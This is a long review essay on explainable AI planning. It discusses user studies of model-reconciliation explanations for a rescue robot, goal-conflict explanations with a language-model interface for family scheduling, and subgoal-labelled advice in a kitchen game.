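In one study, 22 people played the role of the robot. Each justified 12 routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's faulty map. Twelve participants were told only to show that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the teammate's map and their own. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal explanations. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked. But the maps had few differences and there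 was no time limit, so participants had little reason to be brief. They had also been taught how to mark corrections, so the study can't show that people would choose this form of explanation on their own.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their own map and either judged whether it was the best one or merely workable, or passed. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and getting an explanation deducted 5. High scores earned a cash bonus. Depending on the case, the explanation listed all the differences, the minimal set, or a partial set that showed the route was workable but not always that it was the best.

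Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, and they generally recognised when a partial explanation had not shown it to be the best. But these results cover only the people who asked. Participants did not ask in about 40% of the cases where the route looked poor on their own map. They paid for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their map.

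Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human reasoning. The theory assumes that users can find the best plan on their own map and will notice when the robot's route is worse. That is easy with five routes in a table but harder on a map full of junctions, where a commander may not notice a detour and so won't ask about it.

Valmeekam and colleagues studied what people ask when a recommended plan seems impossible. They gave 35 students a delivery task, had them choose a plan, and then showed them a recommendation that was impossible according to the instructions they had read. The system had two facts that the students lacked. Of the 32 students who asked for an explanation, 20 wanted to know why the system had chosen its plan, and 12 wanted to know why it had not chosen theirs.

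Students who asked about the system's plan received both facts at once, and 42% accepted the recommendation. Students who asked about their own plan received one fact and could then ask for the other. Of those who got both facts in two steps, 83% accepted. The students chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the higher acceptance may not be due to splitting up the explanation. The groups were also small, and the percentages are hard to convert to numbers of students, since no whole number out of 20 gives 42%.

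### True facts and a hidden purpose

A robot can explain its route truthfully without mentioning why someone arranged the building as they did. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, extended model reconciliation to cover the aims of the designer, the person who sets up the robot and its surroundings. The added explanation shows that every optimal plan under the current set-up serves the designer's goal. Where possible, it also identifies a change to the set-up that would have given the robot an equally good plan that didn't serve that goal.

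They tested this on 120 people recruited online, in three equal groups. Participants chose routes for six robots, each of which recommended a route past advertisements. Each advertisement took a few seconds to watch and pay was fixed, so participants had a reason to avoid the advertisements. One group got no explanation. Another learned about the robot's limits, for example that it was too wide for a narrow passage. The third also learned that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements and had placed boxes in the way to make sure it did.

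Telling people about the robot's limits helped them avoid routes it couldn't use. In the three scenarios with an impassable route, people given no explanation chose that route 45.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people told about the robot's limits. Disclosing the designer's purpose was meant to help people avoid the advertisements, but it had the opposite effect. When there were only two routes, people told just about the robot's limits avoided the advertisements 55.8% of the time, compared with 18.3% for people who were also told the designer's purpose. The group told about both also trusted the robot and the designer most.

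Participants' comments suggest a reason. Some took the designer's wish as part of their instructions and thought they would fail the task if they avoided the advertisements. Losing a few seconds also mattered little. The percentages come from 120 choices made by 40 people in each group, so a test that treated every choice as independent would overstate how certain the differences are. Still, the gap is large, and it shows that people who better understand why a system recommends something are not necessarily more likely to refuse it.

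### If the corridor is clear after all

Suppose that in the hospital example the robot's sensors mistook a fallen curtain for rubble, so the main corridor is actually clear, although the courtyard really is blocked. The robot has the same map as before, so its search gives the same result, and it tells the commander that both the main corridor and the courtyard are blocked.

The formula compares M_R only with M_H, not with the real building. Sreedharan and colleagues write that the robot's model "need not be the ground truth" and that a robot can explain only what it believes. In this case the commander was right about the corridor, and the explanation replaced that correct belief with the robot's mistaken one. The robot now takes 8 minutes to make a 3-minute trip, and the explanation has given the one person who might have objected a reason to accept the delay.

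A firefighter standing in the corridor can see that the explanation is false. The false explanation may even help, because it states the fact on which the detour depends. An instruction alone to use the loading bay would have given the firefighter nothing to check. Once the firefighter reports that the corridor is clear, the robot can correct its map and plan again. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine this kind of exchange in decision support, with the system revising its own model during the conversation. But people can miss errors they are able to catch, as the pilots who knew about changeable storms showed.

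The remote commander is in a weaker position, with a blueprint that everyone expects to be out of date. Suppose 30% of corridors in such buildings are blocked, and the robot reports 90% of blocked corridors and 10% of clear ones as blocked. Out of 100 corridors, it would correctly report 27 as blocked and wrongly report another 7. It would be sensible for the commander to believe each of these reports, even though about one in five would be wrong.

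The robot's map wrongly shows no way through the main corridor. If the chief asks "why not the main corridor?", the robot gives this false fact as the answer. Planning again with the corridor as a requirement also fails, because the robot can't find a route through it. RADAR-X would let the chief insist on a plan that is worse according to its model, but if the model rules out the chief's alternative, RADAR-X responds by correcting the chief.

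Model reconciliation explains only the differences between the robot's picture of the task and the commander's, so it would miss any error they share. If the loading bay had flooded since both maps were made, the robot and the commander would agree that it was clear, and the explanation would leave out the flooding that made the plan impossible.

The experiments on these explanations did not test how people respond to a false correction. In Chakraborti and colleagues' study, the robot's map determined the right answer, so a participant who doubted it would have lost points. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an unworkable route, but there were no such routes. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. That was reasonable because the robot's map was always right, but it is little evidence of whether their trust would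 fall if the map were wrong.

The 2017 paper required every correction to match the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out that without this rule a planner could give explanations that were false according to its own model, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati later discussed persuasion in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*. The rule prevents deliberate lies, but the model itself can be wrong. A commander outside the hospital who is told "the main corridor is blocked" cannot tell from the message alone whether it is true, and would need a camera image or a call to someone inside to check.

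## Planning a family afternoon: explaining which goals cannot be met together

Sometimes no plan can do everything the user wants. Suppose a parent has one afternoon to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. The cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the parent can't do both. A planner can detect this conflict, but the parent has to decide which of the two matters more.

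Researchers call this oversubscription planning. Every plan must meet the hard goals, while the soft goals are optional, and a limit on time, fuel or another resource makes it impossible to meet them all. The standard method gives each soft goal a utility, a number for how much it is worth, and looks for the plan with the highest total. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) doesn't use these numbers because it assumes that users' preferences are hard to find out and don't fit a formula.

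The user and the planner work in rounds. The user picks some goals to insist on, and the planner looks for a plan that meets them. The user then sees which other goals the plan also meets, asks why a particular goal is missing, and changes the selection.

### Conflicts and corrections

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible trade-offs with two kinds of set. G is the set of all the goals the user would like to meet.

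- A minimal unsolvable subset, or conflict, is a set of goals C ⊆ G that no plan can meet together, although some plan can meet any smaller selection from C.
- A minimal correction set, or correction, is a set of goals R ⊆ G that the user can drop so that some plan meets all the rest, although dropping only part of R would not be enough.

In the parent's case, G is {shopping, cooking, match}. Suppose shopping has a utility of 1, cooking 2 and the match 3.

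| Goals kept | Possible? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, cooking, match | No | |
| Cooking, match | No | |
| Shopping, cooking | Yes | 3 |
| Shopping, match | Yes | 4 |

The only conflict is {cooking, match}. The three goals together are impossible too, but they don't count as a conflict because cooking and the match would still clash without the shopping. The corrections are {cooking} and {match}. The penalty is 2 for dropping the cooking and 3 for dropping the match, so the best choice is to shop and go to the match.

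The utilities determine which correction is best, but they don't affect which goals conflict. A parent who cared more about dinner would get the same explanation but would skip the match.

### Deriving one from the other

A selection of goals is possible as long as it doesn't contain a whole conflict. A correction therefore has to remove at least one goal from every conflict, with no goal removed unnecessarily. In mathematics this is a minimal hitting set, and the relation works in both directions:

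corrections = minimal hitting sets of the conflicts,

conflicts = minimal hitting sets of the corrections.

Fouilhé and colleagues' instructions to their language model include a larger example, with five conflicts among the activities of a parent and a child called Alice:

- Alice's basketball, Alice hanging out with friends, laundry
- Alice hanging out, cooking lunch
- laundry, cooking lunch
- Alice's basketball, cooking lunch
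- Alice's homework, Alice hanging out

Suppose the parent gives up cooking lunch. Two conflicts remain, and both involve Alice hanging out. Dropping the hangout as well resolves them, which gives the correction {lunch, hanging out}. If Alice does hang out, her homework must be dropped, along with either basketball or the laundry. This gives two more corrections, {lunch, homework, basketball} and {lunch, homework, laundry}.

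If the parent insists on cooking lunch, they must give up hanging out, the laundry and basketball, because each conflicts with lunch. These three goals form the fourth and last correction. It drops three goals, while {lunch, hanging out} drops only two, but it is still minimal because restoring any one of the three would create a conflict again. It could also be the best choice if lunch mattered enough.

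The conflicts are the smallest sets of goals that share at least one goal with every correction. {homework, hanging out} is one, since each of the four corrections includes either homework or hanging out. If a set shared no goals with some correction, the parent could drop the goals in that correction and still meet every goal in the set, so the set would not be a conflict.

Finding all the conflicts can take a lot of computing, because 19 goals give 2¹⁹ selections, more than half a million. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, describes ways to avoid testing them all. The program can skip any part of a selection it has already found possible, and any selection that contains one it has found impossible. It can also do this work before the user starts, so that answers appear at once.

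### Answering a question about the plan

Suppose the current plan includes the shopping and the match, and the parent asks why it leaves out cooking. Let Q be the goals in the question and T the goals the plan already meets. The program finds every conflict that lies entirely within T and Q, and removes the goals in Q from it:

answer(Q) = the minimal sets among {C without Q : C is a conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ Q}.

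Here the answer is {match}, so the parent can cook only by giving up the match. If the answer had several sets, the parent would have to give up at least one goal from each. If it had no sets, the parent could add the new goal without giving up anything. If it contained the empty set, the goals in the question would conflict with each other, and dropping other goals wouldn't help.

This is a contrastive explanation, but it covers every plan that includes cooking. Eifler points out that comparing a plan with a single alternative can reveal differences that other alternatives don't share.

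Conflicts suit the question "why can't we do all of this?", while corrections more directly answer "how can I make time to cook?". Neither explains to the parent why two goals clash. Eifler's method does this by loosening the task's limits until the conflict disappears. In one example, a Mars rover with 8 units of energy can't both photograph an icy area and collect a rock sample, but with 9 units it can. The user can then decide whether to find more energy or give up a goal.

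### Do people choose better with these explanations?

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) compared people who could ask about conflicts between goals with people who couldn't. Crowd workers did one of three tasks: planning a family afternoon, parcel deliveries or a Mars rover mission. Each task had 100 participants, half of them with explanations. Eifler's later account gives different numbers for the family afternoon, with 70 people who had explanations and 50 who didn't.

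The family afternoon had 13 goals and 25 conflicts. In one conflict, the parent could do any two of these but not all three: drive a friend to the sports centre, do the grandmother's shopping, and finish the family's own shopping before sport. Each goal had a utility, and participants earned a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high total utility. The planner and the explanations did not use the utilities, because in practice only the user would know their own preferences.

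In the family afternoon task, people who were given explanations had significantly higher totals throughout the 30 minutes. In the delivery task, they were significantly ahead from about 15 minutes on. In the rover task, which had 102 conflicts, their average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. People who had used the tool before did better on the rover task than newcomers, so some newcomers may still have been learning how it worked.

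The exclusion rules probably favoured the group with explanations. The researchers excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and had no equivalent rule for the group without explanations. Eifler reports 31 exclusions among 139 newcomers with explanations, compared with 5 among 92 without. People who never ask questions may also put less effort into the task, so excluding them would raise the average of the group with explanations even if the explanations were useless. The explanations' advantage in the family afternoon was consistent, but its size is uncertain.

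*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier report on the project with 40 people per task, describes some of the difficulties users had. Three weren't sure whether meeting one goal in a conflict ruled out all of the others or just one of them. Giving up any one goal is enough to resolve a conflict. Others wanted to know the rules of the task, such as whether they could leave a guitar at the music lesson, which they couldn't learn from a list of conflicts. These users needed the kind of correction to their understanding of the task that model reconciliation provides.

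Participants never saw the plans themselves, only which goals each plan met. Schmalz, Groß and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations*, asked whether the tool needed to compute plans, since the conflicts already show which selections are possible. They gave 30 people the original tool, 30 a version without plans, and 30 a version that showed conflicts in a chart instead of a list. Neither change gave a consistent advantage. The original tool did significantly better than the version without plans in one task, but the paper identifies that task as the delivery task in one place and as the family afternoon in another. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

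### A language model in front of the solver

A list of conflicts gets hard to read as the number of goals grows, and people don't naturally ask questions in the form a solver needs. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore put a language model between the user and the solver. The solver computes the explanation, and the language model only translates, in three steps:

1. The language model works out what kind of question the user is asking and which goals it concerns. "Do I have the time to buy shoes" becomes a question about whether the plan can include shopping.
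2. The solver finds the conflicts and corrections that answer it.
3. The language model puts the result into ordinary language, for example by telling the parent that cooking dinner would mean cancelling the match.

The system also suggests up to three questions at a time, because people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of any. Before it passes a question to the solver, it shows the user its interpretation of the question.

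The researchers' earlier paper, *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), justified this arrangement by arguing that language models can't plan reliably. That argument is weaker now that the best models solve as many test problems as conventional planners. But there is still a good reason to use a solver for conflicts, because confirming a conflict means ruling out every possible plan, which is harder than checking a single plan.

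Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people recruited online. They randomly assigned 66 to the language-model version and 65 to a version with fixed questions and answer templates. Everyone had 15 minutes to plan a family's day from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The task had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. The goals were worth 37 points in total, but the best set that could be met together was worth 27.

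That selection left out six goals, including the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points, the most for any goal in the task. The drink overlapped with the parent's own sport and kept the family's only driver in the city centre until 5 p.m., when the children's music lessons started elsewhere. Starting with the most valuable goals was a common strategy in the earlier study by Eifler and colleagues, but here it could easily lead people away from the best answer.

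| | Fixed templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average utility (best possible 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |

The difference in utility was not significant, but people with the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier. They asked half as many questions but got at least as much information, because a single question such as "can I add any other goals?" made the system check every remaining goal. On average, their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 queries to the solver.

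In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33). There was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations help people who engage with them, but more motivated people may both ask more questions and plan better. Every participant had access to explanations of some kind, so the study can't show how much either version helped compared with no explanations. The participants were members of the public, and Fouilhé and colleagues leave open whether professional planners would benefit more from the conversations.

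### Where errors can still enter

The language model can misread questions. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions, and the model had correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91. At that rate, a typical participant would have had about one question misread. In most of the failures, the model either asked for a clarification it didn't need or treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it without running the solver. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so a newer one might do better.

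Users may also want to add goals in their own words, such as "never bring kids shopping". The language model must translate these into formal conditions, and if it mistranslates one, the solver will give a correct answer about the wrong goal. The researchers switched this feature off during the study so that everyone had the same task, so the 91% doesn't cover goals added this way.

The language model can also make mistakes when it explains the solver's answer to the parent. Dozens of conflicts would be tedious to read, so the model selects and summarises them. For example, one conflict is between basketball, hanging out and the laundry. A summary saying that Alice can't both play basketball and hang out would be false, because she can do both if the laundry waits. The model is instructed to use only the conflicts and corrections from the solver, but that doesn't guarantee an accurate summary.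 Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries were correct.

The parent would discover some of these mistakes in the next round, because the planner will fail to find a plan if the system was wrong that a goal would fit. But a parent who is wrongly told that a goal won't fit may drop it and never find out. The study did not test whether people notice such errors, and participants using the language model couldn't see the solver's full list to check an answer against it.

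The task description can also leave out a way to avoid a conflict. In the study, every activity had a fixed time, and the language model's instructions ruled out rescheduling. A real parent might stay at home to cook and ask a neighbour to drive the children to the match. Unless someone adds the neighbour to the description, the solver will still report a conflict.

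## A kitchen game: naming the subgoal behind each recommended step

Das and colleagues gave their players a less dependable adviser than the family-afternoon solver, whose answers were right for the task as someone had described it. In their kitchen game, the players, all new to the task, filled several orders, each due at a set time, while the adviser recommended one step after another. Some of the steps were bad, and the adviser was available only for the first two games. The researchers wanted to know whether naming the meal each step was for would help players reject the bad steps and later cook better alone.

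### From a plan to a sentence

The planner works out a complete sequence of actions that fills the orders, although the player sees only the next step. To explain the steps, a search matches each action to a subgoal from a list that the researchers drew up beforehand, which in this game is a list of meals. A template then adds the name of the meal to the recommended action.

In the soup-and-salad kitchen, the best plan is to start the soup, chop the salad, plate the salad and plate the soup. Chopping makes it possible to plate the salad, and plating completes that order, so chopping belongs to the salad. Starting the soup makes it possible to plate the soup, but only four minutes later, with two salad steps in between. The search therefore has to label the four actions soup, salad, salad and soup.

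In that kitchen the labels add little, because "start the soup" already gives away the dish. They matter more when one ingredient can go into several meals. Das and colleagues compared three ways of recommending the same step:

- The action alone: "Chop the tomato."
- The action with a causal-link explanation, which lists three meals that the chopped tomato could go into.
- The action with a subgoal-based explanation: "Chop the tomato for the salad meal."

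The causal-link version gives a true reason for chopping a tomato but doesn't identify which of the three meals the planner is working on. The subgoal version names the meal in one word. This label would work less well in a kitchen where some steps serve two orders, such as heating an oven for both a pie and a tray of potatoes. If the label named only the pie, a cook hurrying to finish the potatoes might skip the step.

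### Two games with advice and one without

Das and colleagues recruited 105 novices and put 15 in each of seven groups, which differed in the advice they received and the explanation that came with it. Two groups received subgoal explanations, and one received flawed advice with no explanation. The first two games came with advice, but the last did not.

Where the advice was flawed, about 85% of the recommendations were still correct. In the others, the researchers replaced the right action with one for a later meal. This made the advice suboptimal rather than invalid. A player could carry out the action, and the later meal would eventually need it, but it used up time that an earlier order needed.

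Players in every group followed the good recommendations at about the same rate, but those given subgoal explanations were better at avoiding the bad ones. That difference was statistically significant in only one of the two games. Das and colleagues also found that subgoal explanations improved players' performance on the task while the advice was available.

The labels seem to have helped players tell good steps from bad ones. If the labels had reduced over-reliance just by making players suspicious, players would also have rejected more of the good steps, like Cook B in the opening section's example. Players in the kitchen game did not reject more good steps.

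The size of the benefit is uncertain. If a game had 40 recommendations, for example, only about 6 would be bad, so one decision would change a player's score for avoiding them by 17 percentage points. Each group also had only fifteen players. With two groups of that size, the true difference has to be slightly more than one standard deviation for an ordinary test to detect it four times out of five. A moderate benefit could easily be significant in one game and not in the other, so the two results don't really conflict, but they also don't show that the benefit is large.

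In the final game, both subgoal groups did significantly better than the group that had received flawed advice without explanation. This is the study's most interesting result, because players no longer had any advice and had to decide for themselves what to do next.

This result has two possible explanations, and both could be true. The labels may have taught people how to organise the work by showing which steps belonged together and which meal came first. Or the comparison group may have picked up bad habits from two games of unexplained steps, some of which served the wrong meal, since players who couldn't tell good steps from bad ones wouldn't know which to imitate. The comparison with that group alone can't separate the two explanations.

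Das and colleagues also ran a preference test with 20 people, who preferred the subgoal explanations. People may ignore an explanation they dislike, so this result is useful to designers. But it is weaker evidence than the game scores, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

### Why the wrong meal gives the step away

The labels were very well suited to exposing the bad steps in this experiment, because each bad step belonged to a later meal and its label named that meal. A player who could see the orders could catch the mistake by comparing one word with the order due next.

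Suppose a salad is due first and a burger later, and the tomato for the salad is already sliced on the board. The right step is to chop the lettuce, but the adviser recommends another tomato, which only the burger needs. The three versions of the advice would look like this.

| Version | What the player reads | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Action alone | Chop the tomato | Remembering that the salad already has its tomato |
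| Causal link | Chop the tomato, which can go into a salad, a burger or a sandwich | The same |
| Subgoal | Chop the tomato for the burger meal | The burger isn't due yet |

The causal-link version may even do some harm here. It lists the salad among the possible meals, so a player looking for a reason to chop the tomato will find one. The list would help if none of the three meals were due next, because a careful player could then see that something was wrong, but they would have to check three names instead of one.

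The check also takes very little effort, unlike tracing a recommended route through a maze, which may partly explain why subgoal explanations helped novices at all. *ACTER* (2024) describes a more demanding kind of explanation, which shows how a different series of earlier actions would have prevented a failure. In its user study, people saw car crashes on a simulated highway along with these explanations, which did not make non-experts better at diagnosing and correcting the failures. That task was harder than the kitchen game, so the two studies don't allow a fair comparison of the explanations. But "for the burger meal" leaves a novice very little to work out, while a novice who reads an alternative history of a crash still has to work out which part of it mattered.

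The researchers introduced the errors deliberately so that they could control them. A conventional planner with a correct description of the kitchen would not normally swap in a step for the wrong meal, but language-model agents make similar mistakes on their own. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) examined specialised models that choose or score an agent's actions in long tasks. The models that chose actions picked the necessary first step when it was their only subgoal. When an easier subgoal was also present, they tended to pursue it before the one that had to come first. General reminders did not prevent the error.

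An agent that starts on the easy burger while the salad is nearly late makes the same mistake that appeared in the kitchen game. A label naming the burger would expose the mistake. The game's labels always did this, because each swapped action kept the name of the meal it really served. But a language model that writes its own explanation could recommend the burger step and describe it as progress on the salad. Comparing that label with the order list would then make the player more likely to trust the bad step.

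The same work found that models judged steps better once they could see the whole episode, because they could then recognise which actions had contributed to the subgoal that had to come first. They were less suited to filtering steps as an agent took them, which is what a person following step-by-step advice has to do. The kitchen's order list partly makes up for not seeing later steps, since it shows what is due and when, but many tasks have no such list.

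### Right meal, wrong step

A step can serve the right subgoal and still be bad. In the soup-and-salad kitchen, the salad is due first, but the cook should start with the soup. If a faulty adviser recommends "Chop the salad for the salad order," the label is accurate and names the order due first, but following the advice makes the soup late.

Now suppose the adviser is working properly and recommends "Start the soup for the soup order." A player who has learned to distrust steps for later meals will reject it, which is an error of under-reliance, even though the same habit helped them catch the bad tomato recommendation.

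Das and colleagues did not find that subgoal explanations made players reject more good advice, so this can't have been a serious problem in their game. The players may have understood the orders well enough to see when it helped to start a later meal early. Or the good steps may have rarely involved starting one early, in which case a simple rule about due times would have worked well. The overall share of good steps that players followed doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. A better test would include good steps for later meals and bad steps for the current one, and report the results for each separately.

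Several other faults would leave the label looking sensible. The step "Plate the soup for the soup order" is impossible while the soup is still cooking, but its label is right. A planner with the wrong cooking time for the soup may schedule the work poorly and still label every step correctly. A label would not have helped the pilots in the Texas storm example, because they already knew the purpose of the suggested route and needed to question the forecast.

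A contrastive explanation could warn the cook who is about to chop the salad, but the comparison would have to come from a second program or a slower, more thorough search. If the planner had compared the two orders of work correctly, it would not have recommended the salad. The new comparison would also still rely on the same cooking times, including any that are wrong. A subgoal label takes less computation but can reveal fewer of the planner's faults.

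All 105 players were novices, so the experiment can't show whether the label would help experienced cooks. A novice may not know which meal a chopped tomato is for, but an experienced cook who has been following the orders probably does, and would learn little from the label. The cook might still find it useful as a quick check on a busy evening.

### What a goal adds to an instruction

One reason for naming the subgoal is that people are bad at inferring it, since a single action can serve many purposes, as with the tomato. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested explanations of reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Participants picked the program's goal from four descriptions. When the explanation described only the program's best next action, they chose correctly 28.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.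 With another method that also focused on the next action, they chose correctly 22.5% of the time.

The kitchen players without labels had more information than this, because they could see a series of recommendations and knew the orders. Whether they could tell which meal each step was for needs to be measured separately from how well they played. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking people what the program is trying to achieve over its next few actions. This question would suit a comparison of the action-only and causal-link versions, but it is too easy for the subgoal version, which shows the answer on the screen.

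Knowing the goal is much less useful without knowing which action to take. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) studied a treasure-hunting game in which fifty people saw complete maps of 24 small dungeons and wrote messages for a partner who would see only nearby squares. Some messages gave actions, such as "go up twice". Others gave the treasure's location, such as "top-left corner", and many gave both.

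A second group of 50 people rated a selection of these messages for helpfulness. Messages with both actions and a goal averaged 64.2, those with only actions 62.5, and those with only a goal 25.0. Ratings varied widely from person to person, and the first two averages are very close. In another experiment, 150 people used the messages to find the treasure, taking about 25 steps on average when the message included actions and 34 when it did not.

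This is consistent with the kitchen results. Adding a goal to an instruction in the dungeon game made little difference to how helpful people found it, and adding a meal to a good recommendation in the kitchen game made little difference to whether players followed it. In both cases, people could proceed with the action alone. The kitchen game also included deliberately bad steps, and the subgoal helped players with those. The low-quality directions in the dungeon game were mostly vague rather than deliberately misleading, so readers had less reason to check an action against its goal.

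Zhou and colleagues also found that people's explanatory messages were longer for maps with more corridors and dead ends (a rank correlation of 0.73) and shorter for maps with more open junctions (−0.74). They suggest that a general direction is enough where a traveller can easily recover from a wrong turn, but that narrow passages call for explicit steps. Kitchens also differ in how easily a cook can recover from a mistake. If the orders have plenty of slack, "work on the salad now" may be enough. The kitchen game allowed only one optimal solution, so the exact step mattered.

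### Learning the work from its labels

Psychologists studied subgoals in teaching long before anyone attached them to a planner's advice. *Improving examples to improve transfer to novel problems* (Catrambone, 1994) starts from the observation that mathematics and physics students often memorise the steps of a worked example without learning the subgoal that each group of steps achieves. They then get stuck on a new problem that has the same subgoals but needs different steps.

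Catrambone's first experiment used probability. In one example, 11 computers are available and scientists take them at random in alphabetical order. The problem asks for the chance that the first three scientists get the computers with the lowest, second-lowest and third-lowest serial numbers. One group of students saw a formula with the numbers filled in:

1 ÷ (11 × 10 × 9) = 1/990.

The other group also saw each scientist's chance on its own labeled line, 1/11 for the first, 1/10 for the second and 1/9 for the third, and then the three multiplied together. The answer is the same, but the second layout highlights a subgoal, which is to find the probability of each event.

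The difference matters when the problem changes. Suppose students choose at random from 17 coat hooks, and the question is whether the seven tallest will get the seven hooks nearest the door, in any order. The first of them can take any of seven hooks, the next any of the remaining six, and so on:

7/17 × 6/16 × 5/15 × … × 1/11.

Someone who has memorised the formula will be inclined to put 1 in the numerator, while a person who has learned to find each event's probability has a reason to ask how many hooks would work.

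Both groups did well on a problem that closely matched the examples. On the problems with new numerators, like the coat hooks, the group that had seen the separate events did better. It was also 11 percentage points ahead on a problem that reversed the roles of people and objects, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.29). Two further experiments supported the main finding that students who learn a subgoal are more likely to solve problems that need a new way of reaching it.

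This could plausibly explain the final kitchen game. Following "chop", "start" and "plate" in a certain order teaches a player one sequence, but a player who also read which meal each step was for may have learned to take an order, gather its steps and fit them around the others. That skill still applies when the orders change. However, Catrambone's students were studying examples in order to learn, while the players were trying to get meals out on time. The subgoal groups played better, but their scores don't show that they did so because they had learned this skill.

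Subgoal labels have also helped over a much longer period. Margulieux, Morrison and Decker (2020), in *Reducing withdrawal and failure rates in introductory programming*, used them in the worked examples of a university course. They note that earlier uses were short-term and that up to half the students in introductory programming courses drop out or fail. Students with the labels did better on the first assessments. Their average exam results were no better than the control group's, but fewer of them failed or dropped out. The labels seemed most helpful to students who might otherwise have struggled.

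An average can hide this kind of benefit, and the kitchen game's groups of 15 were too small to show whether weaker players gained more. The course also suggests that an early advantage may fade as everyone gets more practice. The kitchen game had one unaided round, right after two advised ones, so it can't show how long the advantage would have lasted.

Later in 2023, the same three researchers studied learning more directly in *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023). People played a game alone, watched and interacted with an expert program, and then played alone again. The explanations used concepts instead of subgoals. A concept has to make sense to people who know the game, apply to many positions, and bear on whether the player wins or loses. In Connect 4, where players drop counters into columns and try to get four in a row, one explanation for playing column 4 was that it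 "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row".

The Connect 4 study had 75 participants in five groups. People who received concept explanations improved more than those who saw no information about the program's moves, those who saw only the move, and those who saw the move and a score for each possible move. If the groups were equal in size, the reported statistics imply differences of 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations. Differences this large between small groups often shrink when someone repeats the study, but the result supports the idea that people learn more from the reasons for moves than from the moves themselves.

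About 14% of the explanations that the program retrieved in Connect 4 were wrong, yet people who received the program's explanations improved about as much as people whose explanations followed the experts' definitions exactly. This result is little evidence about the effect of bad advice, because the moves came from a well-trained player, and a learner can copy a good move and forget the wrong reason given for it. In the kitchen game, by contrast, the label was accurate but the step was bad.

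In the second game, Lunar Lander, the player fires small engines to land a spacecraft safely and has to make decisions many times a second. Nearly every action slows the craft, reduces its tilt or saves fuel, so the explanations were long and repetitive. In a study of 105 participants in seven groups, the plain concept explanations did not help. Explanations did help when they left out less urgent reasons and combined repeated steps, as in "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt."

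A reason that applies at almost every step doesn't help a learner decide what to do. The meal names avoided this problem because they changed when the planner moved to another order. If the kitchen had only one very large order, every label would be the same, and players could learn no more from the labels than from the steps alone.

### Finding the subgoals automatically

The researchers listed the kitchen game's subgoals beforehand, which was easy because customers order meals. The subgoals are less obvious when a team searches a collapsed building or a company reorganises its deliveries. If someone has to write a list for each new task, subgoal explanations will take a lot of work to introduce.

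Planning researchers partly solve this problem with landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. To test whether "the salad is chopped" is a landmark, a program can remove every action that makes it true and check whether the goal is still reachable. The goal is then unreachable because an unchopped salad can't be plated, which makes this fact a landmark. The full check can be as hard as planning itself, so programs often use a simplified version of the task in which no action undoes the effects of another. A goal that can't be reached in the simplified task can't be reached in the real one either, so any landmarks this check finds are genuine, though it can miss some.

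Such a search would immediately find the meals in the kitchen game, because filling every order is part of the goal. It would also find many lesser facts, such as a clean board or a chopped tomato, and the program would have to select which to mention. "Chop the tomato so that the tomato is chopped" is useless. "Chop the tomato so that every order goes out" is true, but the same reason applies to every other step. The meal is a good label because it is broader than the first reason and more specific than the second.

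Landmarks also leave out subgoals that only some plans need. In the damaged hospital, the robot could reach the ward through the loading bay or through the hole in the kitchen wall. Neither is a landmark, because the robot could always take the other route. Yet "turn left to reach the loading bay" is probably the explanation the commander would want.

The Connect 4 program automated a different part of the job. Experts defined the concepts, and rules attached them to millions of sample positions. A neural network then learned to place each position close to the explanation that fitted it, so that the program could look up the nearest explanation for a new move. Nobody has to write an explanation for every position, but experts still have to decide what is worth explaining. Das and colleagues also excluded moves that matter only because of a later one, such as advancing a pawn now to capture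 a rook two moves later. A person might most want to know the subgoal for steps like these.

Catrambone doubted that any subject has a single best set of subgoals. An instructor chooses how to divide up the work, and the test is how well students then do on new problems. The same test would suit a program that chooses its own labels. It matters more whether people with those labels catch more bad steps and cook better without help than whether the labels have a sound mathematical basis.

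### Subgoals for a robot that can't see the whole building

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building can find one kind of subgoal from its own map. These subgoals are the openings between explored and unexplored space, each of which might lead to the destination. Stein (2021), in *Generating high-quality explanations for navigation in partially-revealed environments*, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a point about 100 metres away and can either enter a classroom or follow a hallway. A person would expect the classroom to be a dead end and take the hallway, but the robot enters the classroom.

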